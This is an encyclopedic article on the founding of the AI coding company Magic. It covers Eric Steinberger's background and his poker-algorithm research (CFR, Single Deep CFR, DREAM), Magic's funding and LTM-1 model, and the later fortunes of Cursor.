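# The founding of Magic, the AI coding company, and its turn toward AGI

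## The two founders and the ClimateScience charity, to 2022

Magic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro, two engineers from Vienna, started it in 2022 to build an AI that could work as a programmer's colleague, and they later presented the company as a laboratory working toward artificial general intelligence. By early December 2026, Magic had trained several generations of models and published results about them, but it had not put any of them on general release. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a research update Magic published that September, ends with the remark that the team looks forward to "releasing the thing".

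### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies define it differently, and Magic has no single fixed definition. Magic is betting on the large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Its behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules written by people. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Computer code is also text, so the model can write programs the same way.

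Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text well but reacts erratically to small changes in how a user words a request. Reinforcement learning usually comes next, and it uses trial and reward instead of examples to copy. The model attempts a task, gets a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. For a model that repairs software, the reward can be as simple as the tests passing. For a program that plays poker, the subject of Steinberger's own research, it is the chips won.

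A model's context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. This limit affects programmers sooner than most users, because a change in one file can break something in another file thousands of lines away, and a model will miss the problem if the second file is outside its context window. Magic argues that pretraining, reinforcement learning and long context are together enough to build coding agents better than any human and to automate AI research.

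### The school in the Spengergasse

The founders' story starts at the HTL Spengergasse in Vienna's fifth district. An HTL is an Austrian upper secondary school that teaches a technical trade alongside the subjects of the university entrance exam. Pupils normally enter at 14 and stay five years. Steinberger attended from 2013 to 2018, according to his career profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts.

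Both founders were in the school's programme for highly gifted pupils. HTL Spengergasse's *Newsletter September 2024* (2024) describes them as exceptionally able in computing and mathematics, and says the programme let them apply those abilities to real projects. Harald Zumpf, the teacher in charge, ran the programme with no budget, and its pupils did project work for Austrian companies. HTL Spengergasse's *Newsletter April 2025* (2025) includes a notice about Zumpf that must be two years older than the issue, because it says the founders raised 23 million dollars "last week", and they raised that money in February 2023. According to the notice, Steinberger and De Ro said in an interview around that time that they owed their success to the school and to one particular teacher there.

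A school newsletter is not a neutral source on how much the school helped its most successful graduates. The credit is more believable because the founders volunteered it when they had investors to thank instead. Neither newsletter names a project that the two worked on, though, so it is unclear how much of Magic goes back to Zumpf's programme.

The school's account of how the founders met is more reliable than AIM Research's, because the school taught both of them and Zumpf talked about their schooldays in a podcast. AIM Research's *How Magic AI Raised Millions to Revolutionize Coding Without a Single Product* says they met through ClimateScience, the charity that Steinberger co-founded in 2019. De Ro may well have helped out at the charity later, but they did not need it to meet, since they were pupils of the same gifted programme.

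The school also supplied their first hardware. TechCrunch reported in February 2023, in an article the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that Steinberger and his friends wired up the school's computers to train machine learning algorithms. Training is mostly arithmetic that several machines can share, so a room of ordinary school PCs is a reasonable substitute for expensive hardware that teenagers don't have. The article doesn't name the friends, so identifying De Ro as one of them, though likely, is an inference.

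### De Ro's career

Little is publicly documented about De Ro's early career. His best-documented early job is chief technology officer at Firestart, an Austrian firm whose software helps companies map and automate their internal procedures. AIM Research reports this job, but its article seems to have the founders' first meeting wrong, so the claim should be treated with a little caution. De Ro has also been linked to Automic Software, an Austrian maker of programs that run and schedule companies' IT jobs, and to ÖBB, the Austrian federal railways, but the evidence for both is weaker. HTL Spengergasse mentions that both founders gained some work experience between school and Magic, but names no employer. Tech.eu's *CapitalG makes series A bet on Austrian/British AI assistant startup Magic.dev*, a trade press report from February 2023, describes De Ro only as an Austrian entrepreneur.

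Steinberger, the chief executive, has given most of Magic's interviews, so the lighter press coverage of De Ro doesn't show that he mattered less. If the outline of De Ro's career is right, only he had built and run software for paying business customers. Steinberger had spent the same years in research posts and at a charity.

### Steinberger's early path

In a podcast interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Steinberger says he had what he jokingly calls a midlife crisis at 14 and went looking for something meaningful to do. He spent about a year on physics, mathematics, biology and medicine. Then he came across the idea of AI and settled on it, because a machine that could do all of those things would spare him from choosing among them. Mathematics came most naturally to him, but he doubted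 that much of it would be useful to anyone.

Steinberger could not program at that point, and by his own account he was interested in computers only because AI required them. He took two months to understand the first research paper he read. He learned much of what he knew outside the classroom. According to a biography on the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Eric Steinberger* page, he studied physics and computer science from the age of 14 through OpenCourseWare, the free online lecture material from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

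The interview bears on whether Magic aimed at AGI from the beginning or adopted the label later. Steinberger says that around 2017, while still at school, he gave a conference presentation listing the problems that stood between existing AI and AGI. He adds that the list was wrong and that he knew so at the time. This is a founder's recollection, from a time when he was already running a company that sought AGI, and the host, who introduces him as a "wunderkind", does not press him to name the conference. But in the TechCrunch report of 2023, when Magic still presented itself mainly as a maker of programming tools, he had already spoken of spending years exploring possible paths to AGI. That makes his early interest fairly believable, though it does not show what he and De Ro planned for the company.

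The Org lists his 2015 internship in 3D design and animation at Demner, Merlicek & Bergmann, an advertising agency, followed in 2017 by a student research post in robotics at the Technical University of Vienna and an assistantship in optimisation (the mathematics of finding the best solution under constraints) at the University of Luxembourg. He worked briefly at MIT in 2019. The Org lists that work under economics and agriculture, the Council for Inclusive Capitalism under digital agriculture, and the charity's own website under AI for sustainable development, but these appear to be three descriptions of one job. He also worked part-time as a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory while at university.

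That university was Cambridge, where he read computer science. The sources disagree on whether he graduated. Tech.eu calls him a Cambridge graduate, The Org lists a bachelor's degree with honours, and TechCrunch mentions a computer science degree, but Steinberger himself told Sequoia Capital that he dropped out. He concluded "I can do two things. I cannot do three" after about three months of trying to study, do research for Facebook and run ClimateScience at once, which he found unbearable.

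Steinberger's own version is the one to believe. The charity's team page lists him as a computer science dropout, and his biographies at the Council for Inclusive Capitalism and on the *Eric Steinberger* page of WISE, an education body, say he completed one year and then ended his studies early. These biographies present him as head of an educational charity, which had no obvious reason to advertise an unfinished degree, whereas a founder raising venture capital might. The Org's own dates also fit poorly with its claim. It lists him at Cambridge from 2018 to 2020, but a Cambridge bachelor's degree normally takes three years. Those dates are consistent with his finishing the first year and leaving during the second, after the charity had started. Tech.eu also describes Steinberger as De Ro's "UK co-founder", though he comes from Vienna, so its reporter was probably working from a rough summary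 of his life.

### ClimateScience

Steinberger founded the charity in 2019 with Isabel Key, a Cambridge natural sciences student who specialised in zoology. That year there were fires in the Amazon, heatwaves across Europe and floods in India. According to ClimateScience's *Understanding climate change shouldn't be so complicated*, the two searched online for how to solve climate change and found little except anxiety and advertisements for eco-friendly products, so they set out to provide plain teaching material about solutions.

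The charity offered lessons and activities to schools, businesses and people at home. It also runs an Olympiad, a contest for students. Steinberger credited free online teaching with his own start in research, and ClimateScience's *Meet the team!* page presents the charity as his way of giving the next generation the same chance. Key led the work on content but left in early 2020 and went into research at Oxford on nature-based solutions to climate change. The growth that followed was therefore largely the work of volunteers Steinberger recruited.

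Volunteers did most of the work. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that he and his colleagues still ran the charity like a startup, with clear objectives and very long hours, and that they were effectively making a software product, except that there was "no money in, no money out". That cannot have been literally true for long, since the charity's current team page lists a head of finance and fundraising, but it conveys how small the budget was.

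ClimateScience is usually said to have had 1,200 volunteers from 40 countries and to have reached more than a million learners. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism and WISE both give these figures in identical wording, so they count as a single source, which was almost certainly the charity itself. The number of volunteers is plausible, and Steinberger later spoke of about 1,000. The million is harder to interpret, because "reach" could mean pupils who worked through a course or people who once opened a page. The text also includes no measure of what anybody learned.

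The charity has continued since Steinberger stopped running it. Its undated team page lists Michael Bäcklund, a climate and peace activist, as president. Ten others handle products, design, translation, content, software, community, the Olympiad, staffing, development and finance, and at least three of them were students when they wrote their entries. Steinberger is listed as a trustee and also as chief executive, but the second title is evidently out of date, because he told Sequoia that he no longer runs the charity. He returned to AI in 2022, after deciding that AGI was closer than he had thought.

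Steinberger led ClimateScience for three years, but in the Sequoia Capital interview he claims that there was "no transfer at all" between running the charity and running Magic. He explains that the charity had about a thousand volunteers and almost no money, while Magic, at the time of the interview, had some 20 engineers and a very large sum from investors.

He is right that the two jobs differ. Someone who leads volunteers has to keep the interest of people who can leave at any moment and lose nothing, and has to divide the work into pieces that a student can finish in an evening. Someone who leads 20 specialists has to hire each of them against rich competitors and decide which experiments deserve the scarce computing time. But "no transfer at all" seems inconsistent with his description, moments earlier in the same conversation, of a charity run like a startup that shipped a software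 product. He had at least practised recruiting people to a cause without being able to pay them, and a new company with a distant goal needs some of that too. His claim is most convincing on the technical side, because he could learn nothing about training a language model from running a charity that made lessons about climate change.

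## Steinberger's research on poker algorithms, 2017 to 2020

Steinberger was still at school in Vienna when he sent an email several pages long to Johannes Heinrich, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Heinrich had written his doctorate under David Silver, one of the people behind the Go program AlphaGo. As Steinberger later told Sequoia Capital, he said he was going to beat the algorithm from Heinrich's doctorate, listed ten ideas for doing it and admitted he didn't know whether any would work. He wanted Heinrich to criticise his work every two weeks for a year, and not to go easy on him because of his age, and Heinrich agreed.

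The project nearly failed. Towards the end, Steinberger and Heinrich had a version neither of them liked, and Heinrich was close to giving up. Steinberger went for a walk, wondered whether he was capable of the work, and went back to programming. A month or two later he had something they were willing to publish.

This is Steinberger's own account, but his first paper supports the main point. In *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Steinberger (2019) thanks Heinrich for his mentorship, the school in the Spengergasse for access to its infrastructure, and Sebastian De Ro for his contribution to auxiliary tools in the code. So the two founders had worked on an AI project together at least three years before Magic, though De Ro played a supporting part. The acknowledgments also make it more likely that De Ro was among the friends who wired up the school's computers.

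### Why a poker program has to randomise

Chess players see the whole board, so a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it. Poker is an imperfect-information game, in which players cannot see everything that matters, and opponents can exploit a predictable player. They learn to fold to someone who bets only with strong cards and to call someone who always bluffs. A player therefore has to bet some of the time and hold back the rest, with the same cards. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Any fixed choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it, but no opponent can expect to beat a player who picks randomly, with each option equally likely.

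A strategy that assigns probabilities to actions in this way is called a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is especially useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays each seat half the time cannot lose on average, however good the opponent is.

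A strategy's exploitability is the amount per game that a perfect opponent would win against it, which is zero at equilibrium. Poker researchers usually give it in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. For scale, Steinberger mentions that 10 thousandths per hand is a good winning margin between humans in two-player limit hold'em.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

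Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, dates from a 2007 paper by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues. The program plays against itself and calculates a regret for each action at every decision, which is what the action would have earned minus what the current strategy earns there. It then multiplies the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The program adds up these weighted regrets over many rounds.

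A rule called regret matching turns the totals into the next strategy. The program plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals and skips the rest. Suppose raising has a total regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2. The positive totals add up to 4, so the program raises with probability 3/4, calls with probability 1/4 and never folds. If the opponent adapts and raising starts to lose money, the total for raising falls and the program raises less often. When no total is positive, standard CFR gives every action the same probability.

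The players' strategies usually keep changing in response to each other from round to round, but their averages over all rounds settle. If neither player's average regret exceeds a small number ε, the two average strategies are within 2ε of a Nash equilibrium. The guaranteed distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, although CFR tends to converge faster in practice.

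In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, to essentially solve the two-player limit form of Texas hold'em. No one had done that before for a serious imperfect-information game that people play competitively. But CFR in its original form needs a table with an entry for every situation a player can face. Limit hold'em has more than 10<sup>14</sup> of these, and the no-limit game has about 10<sup>160</sup> states. Researchers got around this by grouping similar situations into buckets and solving the smaller game that resulted. Designing the buckets takes a lot of poker knowledge, and the strategies can be highly exploitable in the real game.

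### Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR

Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced the table with a neural network. Noam Brown, then at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI Research, had already helped build Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. In each round, Deep CFR plays through a sample of hands, trying every action for one player and sampling one action for the other. It stores the regrets it finds and trains a value network to predict them, which lets it estimate regrets in new situations from similar ones. Regret matching then uses those predictions to produce the next strategy.

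To handle the averaging, Deep CFR stores samples of the strategies it used and, at the end, trains a separate network to imitate their average. In Flop Hold'em, a shortened form of the game with over a billion decision situations, the method reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind with networks of fewer than 100,000 parameters. The previous leader, Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), reached 47. Heinrich and Silver had published NFSP in 2016, and it is almost certainly the algorithm that Steinberger had promised to beat, but Brown's group beat it first.

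Steinberger's paper followed two months later, in January 2019. Single Deep CFR keeps the value network from every round and has no average-strategy network. At the start of each hand, it draws one value network to play throughout, with probability proportional to the network's round number, so later networks come up more often.

CFR's average gives a round's strategy more weight in situations that the strategy often reaches. Drawing a network only once per hand applies this weighting automatically, because a network whose strategy seldom leads to a situation will seldom be in use when that situation arises. Steinberger proves that his method would reproduce the average exactly if the value networks were perfect. Deep CFR might not, even then, because it works from a limited sample of past strategies.

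The networks have to be stored on disk, but they take up little space. Each is less than 400 kilobytes, and all the networks stored in the larger experiment came to 120 megabytes. Deep CFR needed about 25 gigabytes of memory for each player's strategy samples.

Steinberger used the same value networks for Single Deep CFR and Deep CFR, so any difference between them had to come from the averaging. In Leduc poker, a toy game with a six-card deck, Single Deep CFR had the lower exploitability across five runs, even though he had picked settings that favoured Deep CFR. It also clearly won when the two played each other at a version of Flop Hold'em with five public cards instead of three, with three million hands per measurement. Steinberger then compared the probabilities that the two methods gave to each action. The total difference was only 0.012 at the first decision but 0.175 after five actions,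 so the average-strategy network was losing accuracy deep into the hand.

The advantage was smaller in a larger version of Leduc, with twelve card ranks and up to six bets per round. Randomly discarding some of the stored networks made exploitability stop falling and begin to oscillate, even when 1,000 were kept. Brown and colleagues, who describe Steinberger's variant in the conference version of their paper, however, expect that a subset of the networks can still play well.

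Steinberger signed the Single Deep CFR paper as a Cambridge undergraduate, although Sequoia's host says that he "one-upped" Brown as a high schooler. In his own more modest and more accurate account, he beat Brown's method slightly after a couple of years' work, compared with Brown's three months, and Brown would have found the improvement the next day. Single Deep CFR keeps all of Deep CFR's training and changes only how the final strategy is derived from it. It is still a real result for a student's first paper, and it prompted Brown to get in touch.

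### DREAM and learning without a simulator

Steinberger got his part-time job at Facebook AI Research through Brown and worked with him for about two years. Steinberger remembers calls in which they resolved a problem that might otherwise have become a six-month project. In June 2020 they published a new algorithm with Adam Lerer, another Facebook researcher, in a paper that lists ClimateScience as Steinberger's second affiliation.

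In *DREAM*, Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) set out to avoid the perfect simulator that Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR require. Those algorithms try every action at a decision, so the simulator must be able to return to the same point and play on differently. This is easy for poker software, but a negotiator cannot make an offer, see how it goes, and then rewind the meeting to try another. DREAM learns only from games played forward once, trying one action per decision.

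The program still needs a value for the actions it did not try. The standard solution is to divide the chosen action's result by the probability of choosing it and assign zero to the others. This is correct on average, because an unlikely action's result is given more weight when it is chosen, but the individual estimates are extremely noisy. Steinberger and his co-authors tested Single Deep CFR with this sampling alone, and it performed poorly.

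DREAM reduces the noise with a baseline b, a second neural network's prediction of what the action is worth. If v is the value that play then produces, the estimate for the sampled action is b + (v − b)/p, and for every other action it is simply b. Only the error in the prediction gets divided by p. Take an action with a true value of 100 that the program chooses a quarter of the time, and suppose the baseline predicts 90:

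| | Estimate if chosen (p = 0.25) | Estimate if not chosen | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 400 | 0 | 100 | about 173 |
| Baseline of 90 | 130 | 90 | 100 | about 17 |

The standard deviation in this example is |v − b| × √((1 − p)/p). The baseline is off by 10, while entering zero would be off by 100, so using the baseline reduces the noise by a factor of ten. A poor baseline would leave more noise but would not shift the average.

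At least one text version of the paper has a minus sign before the fraction in the neural form of the rule, though the general form a few pages earlier has the correct plus. With a minus, the estimates in the example would be 50 and 90, and they would average 80 instead of 100.

One round of DREAM works as follows:

1. The program plays a batch of hands against itself, 900 of them in Leduc. The player who is learning sometimes acts at random, so that every action gets tried.
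2. Starting from the result of each hand, the program works backwards and computes the baseline-adjusted value of every action at each decision.
3. It subtracts the value of its current strategy from each of these and stores the differences, which are its noisy samples of regret.
4. It trains a value network on the stored samples. Regret matching on the network's predictions gives the next strategy.
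5. It updates the baseline network on recent hands, and the other player takes a turn at learning.

DREAM plays its finished strategy by drawing one stored value network per hand, as Single Deep CFR does. Its baseline network takes both players' private cards as input, but this gives no unfair advantage because DREAM uses that network only in training.

Few of DREAM's parts were new. The one-action sampling and the baselines came from earlier work on CFR with tables, and the value network came from Deep CFR. DREAM's contribution was to make them work together with a learned baseline. This fits well with how Steinberger described his research of this period to Sequoia Capital. He called it "synthesis", by which he meant reading every paper he could and combining the pieces with some modification.

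The team tested DREAM on Leduc and Flop Hold'em, running each experiment three times. In Leduc, DREAM needed about 100 times fewer samples than NFSP and matched Single Deep CFR, which used the simulator. In Flop Hold'em, it was far less exploitable than NFSP after several days of training.

Matching Single Deep CFR is the more impressive of DREAM's Leduc results. The hundredfold gain over NFSP is harder to interpret, because Steinberger and colleagues tried a range of settings for DREAM but used the settings from NFSP's original paper for NFSP. For Flop Hold'em, they took NFSP's settings from a similar game. They also could not compute exploitability exactly in Flop Hold'em, so they trained another program to beat DREAM and measured its winnings, though a stronger opponent might have won more.

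The theoretical guarantee is also limited to two-player zero-sum games, and it weakens very quickly as games get longer. The bound on average regret contains the term (A/ε)<sup>d</sup>, where A is the largest number of actions at a decision, ε is now the share of random exploration, and d is the number of decisions a player may face in one game. With three actions and random play half the time, this term is 6<sup>d</sup>, which is 36 for two decisions and about 60 million for ten. A worst-case bound can be much too pessimistic, so it was an open question whether DREAM would struggle in long games.

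### How later research judged the approach

It did struggle, and *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to the division by p. A baseline shrinks the number being divided, but it is never perfect, and the program divides repeatedly over a long game. The paper's method, also called ESCHER, uses the learned value directly as the estimate, without dividing. To make this work, the learning player picks its training actions from a distribution that stays the same from round to round.

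In their measurements, DREAM did well in small games and badly in large ones. In Leduc, its baseline cut the variance of its estimates from 2,200 to about 280. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's moves, DREAM's variance was about 46 million and ESCHER's was 0.26, though the two played about equally well. In dark chess, a far larger game that also hides the opponent's moves, ESCHER won more than 90% of its matches against DREAM and NFSP, and neither of those did better than a player moving at random.

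Rudolph and colleagues questioned whether this family of methods was worth the trouble. The alternative is policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions that earned more become more likely. Many researchers had assumed that in games like poker these methods would keep cycling through strategies. Rudolph and colleagues did 7,000 training runs on five games and computed exploitability exactly. General-purpose policy-gradient methods did better, and ESCHER was "uniformly noncompetitive". Gabriele Farina worked on both this paper and the ESCHER paper, so hostility towards ESCHER is an unlikely explanation for the result.

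Rudolph and colleagues did not run DREAM. They criticise it only in their discussion of earlier work, for the same noise that McAleer and colleagues had measured. If ESCHER beats DREAM in large games and loses to policy gradients there, DREAM would probably lose too, but that is an inference. None of the five games is poker, four are closely related, and every run stopped after 10 million steps. They say they have not proved their hypothesis.

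CFR has also lost part of its theoretical lead over policy gradients, which for years lacked the convergence proofs that CFR had for this kind of game. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method playing itself approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games of this type. The proof is for a regularized equilibrium, a slightly altered version of the usual one, and it applies to the best strategy found during training, which may not be the last one.

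The line of work that Steinberger joined has continued, and although DREAM is out of date, its learned baseline is still in use. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built two new algorithms on faster forms of CFR and used DREAM's method to reduce noise. They chose it over ESCHER's because ESCHER needs very accurate values and therefore long training. In Flop Hold'em against five simple rule-based players, their algorithms won more than 11 chips per game on average, while DREAM lost 2, give or take 3. They did not test against the policy-gradient methods that had done best for Rudolph and colleagues, so that dispute remains open.

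Neither of Steinberger's papers mentions AGI. The DREAM paper suggests uses in negotiation, market decisions and fleets of self-driving cars, all of which are still contests or joint decisions with a score to maximise. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that he had a list of obstacles to AGI, and that the one he could not work out at all was how to make a model reason outside such restricted domains. Language models, especially those trained on code, later made him think he could solve this problem.

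## Starting Magic and pitching an AI colleague for programmers, 2022 to 2023

When Steinberger co-founded ClimateScience in 2019, he thought AGI was about 20 years away. He later told Sequoia Capital that he "would never have started anything else" if he had known how close it was.

Early code models changed Steinberger's mind. Reinforcement learning (RL) had worked for a decade, but only in restricted domains such as poker, where the rules list every legal action and the game supplies a score. Language models could respond to requests on nearly any subject but were poor at reasoning. His idea was to take the language models and "make them do the RL stuff", in the hope of combining RL's skill with the language models' breadth. He didn't explain why code models mattered most, but a likely reason is that RL can use a program's test results as its reward.

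Combining two methods doesn't always preserve the strengths of both, and Steinberger said in 2024 that nobody had yet published a successful recipe. But the idea has held up, since RL is now an ordinary stage in training a language model.

He gave much the same reasons at the time. "I spent years exploring potential paths to artificial general intelligence," he told TechCrunch in February 2023. He said that when language models arrived, he saw that combining them with his research on "neural memory and reinforcement learning" might produce a software engineer that felt like a colleague. His two poker papers, including DREAM, involve reinforcement learning, but neither is about neural memory, so that part of his research was probably unpublished.

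### The AGI to-do list

Steinberger still keeps a version of the list he presented while at school, and it is a running joke inside Magic. By 2024 he considered several obstacles more or less solved, including long context, handling images as well as text, and making reasonably smart models cheap to run. The main remaining obstacle was what he called "general domain long horizon reliability", the ability to finish long tasks in any subject without going wrong.

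Small error rates add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

Steinberger's proposed remedy was inference-time compute, meaning computation used while the model works on a task. Programmers type most lines quickly and think hard about a few decisions. Steinberger wanted a model to do the same, using up to a million times the usual computation on a token that mattered. The simplest known version is to generate many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one success, but the method still needs a way to identify it. Steinberger thought this method was "not terrible" and that much better ones were possible. He also wanted them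 for financial reasons, since he would rather spend a billion dollars on pretraining and a little more on inference than ten billion on pretraining.

He said the list would remain hypothetical until someone builds AGI. But it gave him a direction, and he says he prefers to have a definite question before he starts an intense project.

### The first $28 million

The best date for the company's start is March 2022, when Steinberger began his job at Magic, according to his profile on The Org. That may be when he started work rather than when the founders registered the company. Magic's own announcements give only the year.

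Sequoia's host met him late that year, when most of the startups she saw were pitching marketing or email assistants. She remembers Magic as the first to pitch her "AI that feels like a colleague". Her firm later invested, which may bias her memory of the pitch.

On 6 February 2023, Magic announced a $23 million funding round led by CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. The other named investors were Amplify Partners, Elad Gil and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub who had helped create its programming assistant, Copilot. Jill Chase of CapitalG joined Magic's board. The round brought Magic's total funding to $28 million, according to the press release, which Venture Capital Access Online published as *Magic.dev Raises $28 Million To Build AI Software Engineer* (2023).

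That leaves $5 million from earlier, and it is unclear who supplied it. Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”* dates the $28 million to 2022 and 2023, so the $5 million probably came in 2022. Startup Intros' database entry *Series A funding round for Magic raising $23M in February 2023* lists many more backers than Magic announced, including Paul Graham, a founder of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Such databases sometimes mix up rounds, so some of these people may have invested earlier, but the entry is not reliable enough to confirm this.

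Magic had six employees at the time and planned to grow to 25, according to SiliconANGLE's *Magic raises $23M to build an AI-driven tool* (2023).

### What the colleague was supposed to do

The obvious comparison was GitHub Copilot, which suggested how to continue the code a programmer was typing. More than 1.2 million people had used it, according to Techzine's *Magic wants to compete with Github Copilot and just got funded*. Magic wanted programmers to describe a change in English and discuss it with the AI, which would then edit the code. Magic's tool would also explain existing code, warn about bugs and learn about the project and its user over time. Steinberger told TechCrunch that it could help new employees navigate old code with less coaching.

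In 2024 he distinguished more sharply between an assistant, which the user has to micromanage, and a colleague. The user tells a colleague what they want and answers a few questions, but never has to point out a bug. He doubted that he could stop reviewing the code at 96% reliability, and thought it would take at least 99%. He was also reluctant to launch anything less than a colleague, though he admitted that Magic would probably have to. In 2023 he had been more relaxed about this, saying that "early releases will need human supervision" on the way to an AI that could finish large tasks alone.

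Magic based its pitch on a new neural network architecture that, in the company's words, "can read 100 times more lines of code than Transformers". The transformer is the design behind most large language models. In its standard form, it compares each token with every token before it, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Reading 100 times more code would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons, which made a different architecture attractive. But transformers have no fixed maximum length, so the claim is hard to interpret without knowing which transformer Magic had in mind.

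The public couldn't check the claim because the tool was still "launching soon", with a waitlist for interested programmers. Mike Dauber of Amplify Partners said he was impressed by how much better Magic was than anything else his firm had seen. This suggests that investors had seen a working version, but he made the comment while announcing his own investment.

Copilot's makers were also facing a lawsuit over their use of licensed code. Techzine, which mistakenly lists Gil as a founder, reports that Magic was working to keep copyrighted code out of its suggestions and to cite sources where it could.

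Magic's February press release already ended by describing the company as a public benefit corporation "dedicated to building and safely deploying aligned, superhuman AGI". A public benefit corporation is an American for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Tech.eu reported the ambition the next day. *Magic* (2023), the announcement by lead investor CapitalG, focused on the high cost of programmers and the money that better tools could save. The press release's headline and most of its text made the same case, which was easier to make to customers.

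### LTM-1

Magic announced LTM-1, the first of its "Long-Term Memory" models, on 6 June 2023. Its context window was 5 million tokens, which Magic said was about 500,000 lines of code or 5,000 files. That would cover most code repositories, so Magic's assistant could consider a whole project when suggesting code.

Kanaries' summary of the announcement, *Longterm Memory ChatGPT*, attributes the context window to a new design called the Long-term Memory Network. Magic had to write its own software to train and run it, from the low-level code on the graphics chips to the code that split the model across a cluster.

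SourceForge's *LTM 1* repeats Magic's claim of a window 50 times larger than a transformer's, which implies a comparison with windows of 100,000 tokens. The ratio would be more than 1,500 if the comparison were with the roughly 3,200 tokens that Kanaries gives for ChatGPT. The window's size of 5 million tokens is more useful than the ratio because it doesn't depend on which transformer is used for comparison.

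LTM-1 was a prototype with fewer parameters than the leading models of the time, which limited its capabilities. Magic intended to train larger versions with more computing power and hoped that the long window would make its models more reliable. A model with a long window can accept more text, but it may still fail to find a fact in that text or connect that fact with another. Magic published a test of these abilities in *100M Token Context Windows*, its August 2024 announcement of LTM-2-mini.

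Few people could try LTM-1. According to LLM Reference, a catalogue of language models, Magic used it in an early-access coding product but offered no public API through which other companies' software could use it. Kanaries directed its readers to a waitlist. Some testers probably got access, but most programmers could judge the model only by Magic's description.

### The case for owning the model

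A startup could have built a coding assistant much more cheaply by renting a model from OpenAI or another lab. Steinberger rejected this partly because he wanted to solve the problems on his list himself. If Magic waited for a supplier to solve them, he told Sequoia, it "might as well start the company three years later". He could have put more stress on a practical reason, which is that nobody was renting out a model with a 5-million-token window like LTM-1's.

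Steinberger's main business argument was that a model's owner can take away the profits of any company that depends on it. Suppose a coding tool costs $20 a month and its maker pays $10 of that for the model. The model's owner could double the price of the next version, eliminating the margin, and then sell its own coding tool for $15. Steinberger saw no reason for a laboratory to leave a $100 billion business to a customer when it could build the same thing itself. He expected companies to profit by making AGI or hardware, and "never at the application level".

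Sequoia's host objected that companies worth tens of billions had been built on rented cloud computing. Steinberger replied that Netflix, Airbnb and Uber are much harder to copy than a chat interface. He said "a couple guys" were working on Magic's own application, which a new startup could afford to build. He conceded that renting might be fine in markets where no single company takes most of the revenue, but he didn't expect programming to be one of them.

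He said openly that if a training run failed, the money would be gone. He was betting that AGI would cost far less than $100 billion, which would let a company with enough hardware compete with others that had much more.

### How Cursor and Cognition fared

Cursor is the best counterexample to Steinberger's claim that there would be no value at the application level. It also started in 2022, Friedman backed it too, and it grew mainly by offering other companies' models in a code editor. By May 2026 its sales had reached an annual rate of $3 billion. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August in a share deal that valued it at $60 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, puts its revenue from then until the end of September at $608 million, or about $4.6 billion a year.

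He was more accurate about the danger of depending on a supplier. Two weeks after the sale, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it came and dropped the plan on 2 December under a new agreement with SpaceX. The editor, now called Grok Build, also still offers models from Anthropic and Google.

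This differed from the squeeze Steinberger had described, because OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years before a rival model-maker bought Cursor, and OpenAI said it couldn't trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms. Steinberger was right that OpenAI and Anthropic would launch their own coding agents. But Cursor could offer its users several competing models, so no model's owner could easily double its price. His argument is much stronger where there is only one good supplier.

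Cursor was nevertheless moving toward models of its own. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, based on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with Musk's AI business in July. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) said a main benefit was access to SpaceX's computing power, which would allow stronger and cheaper models.

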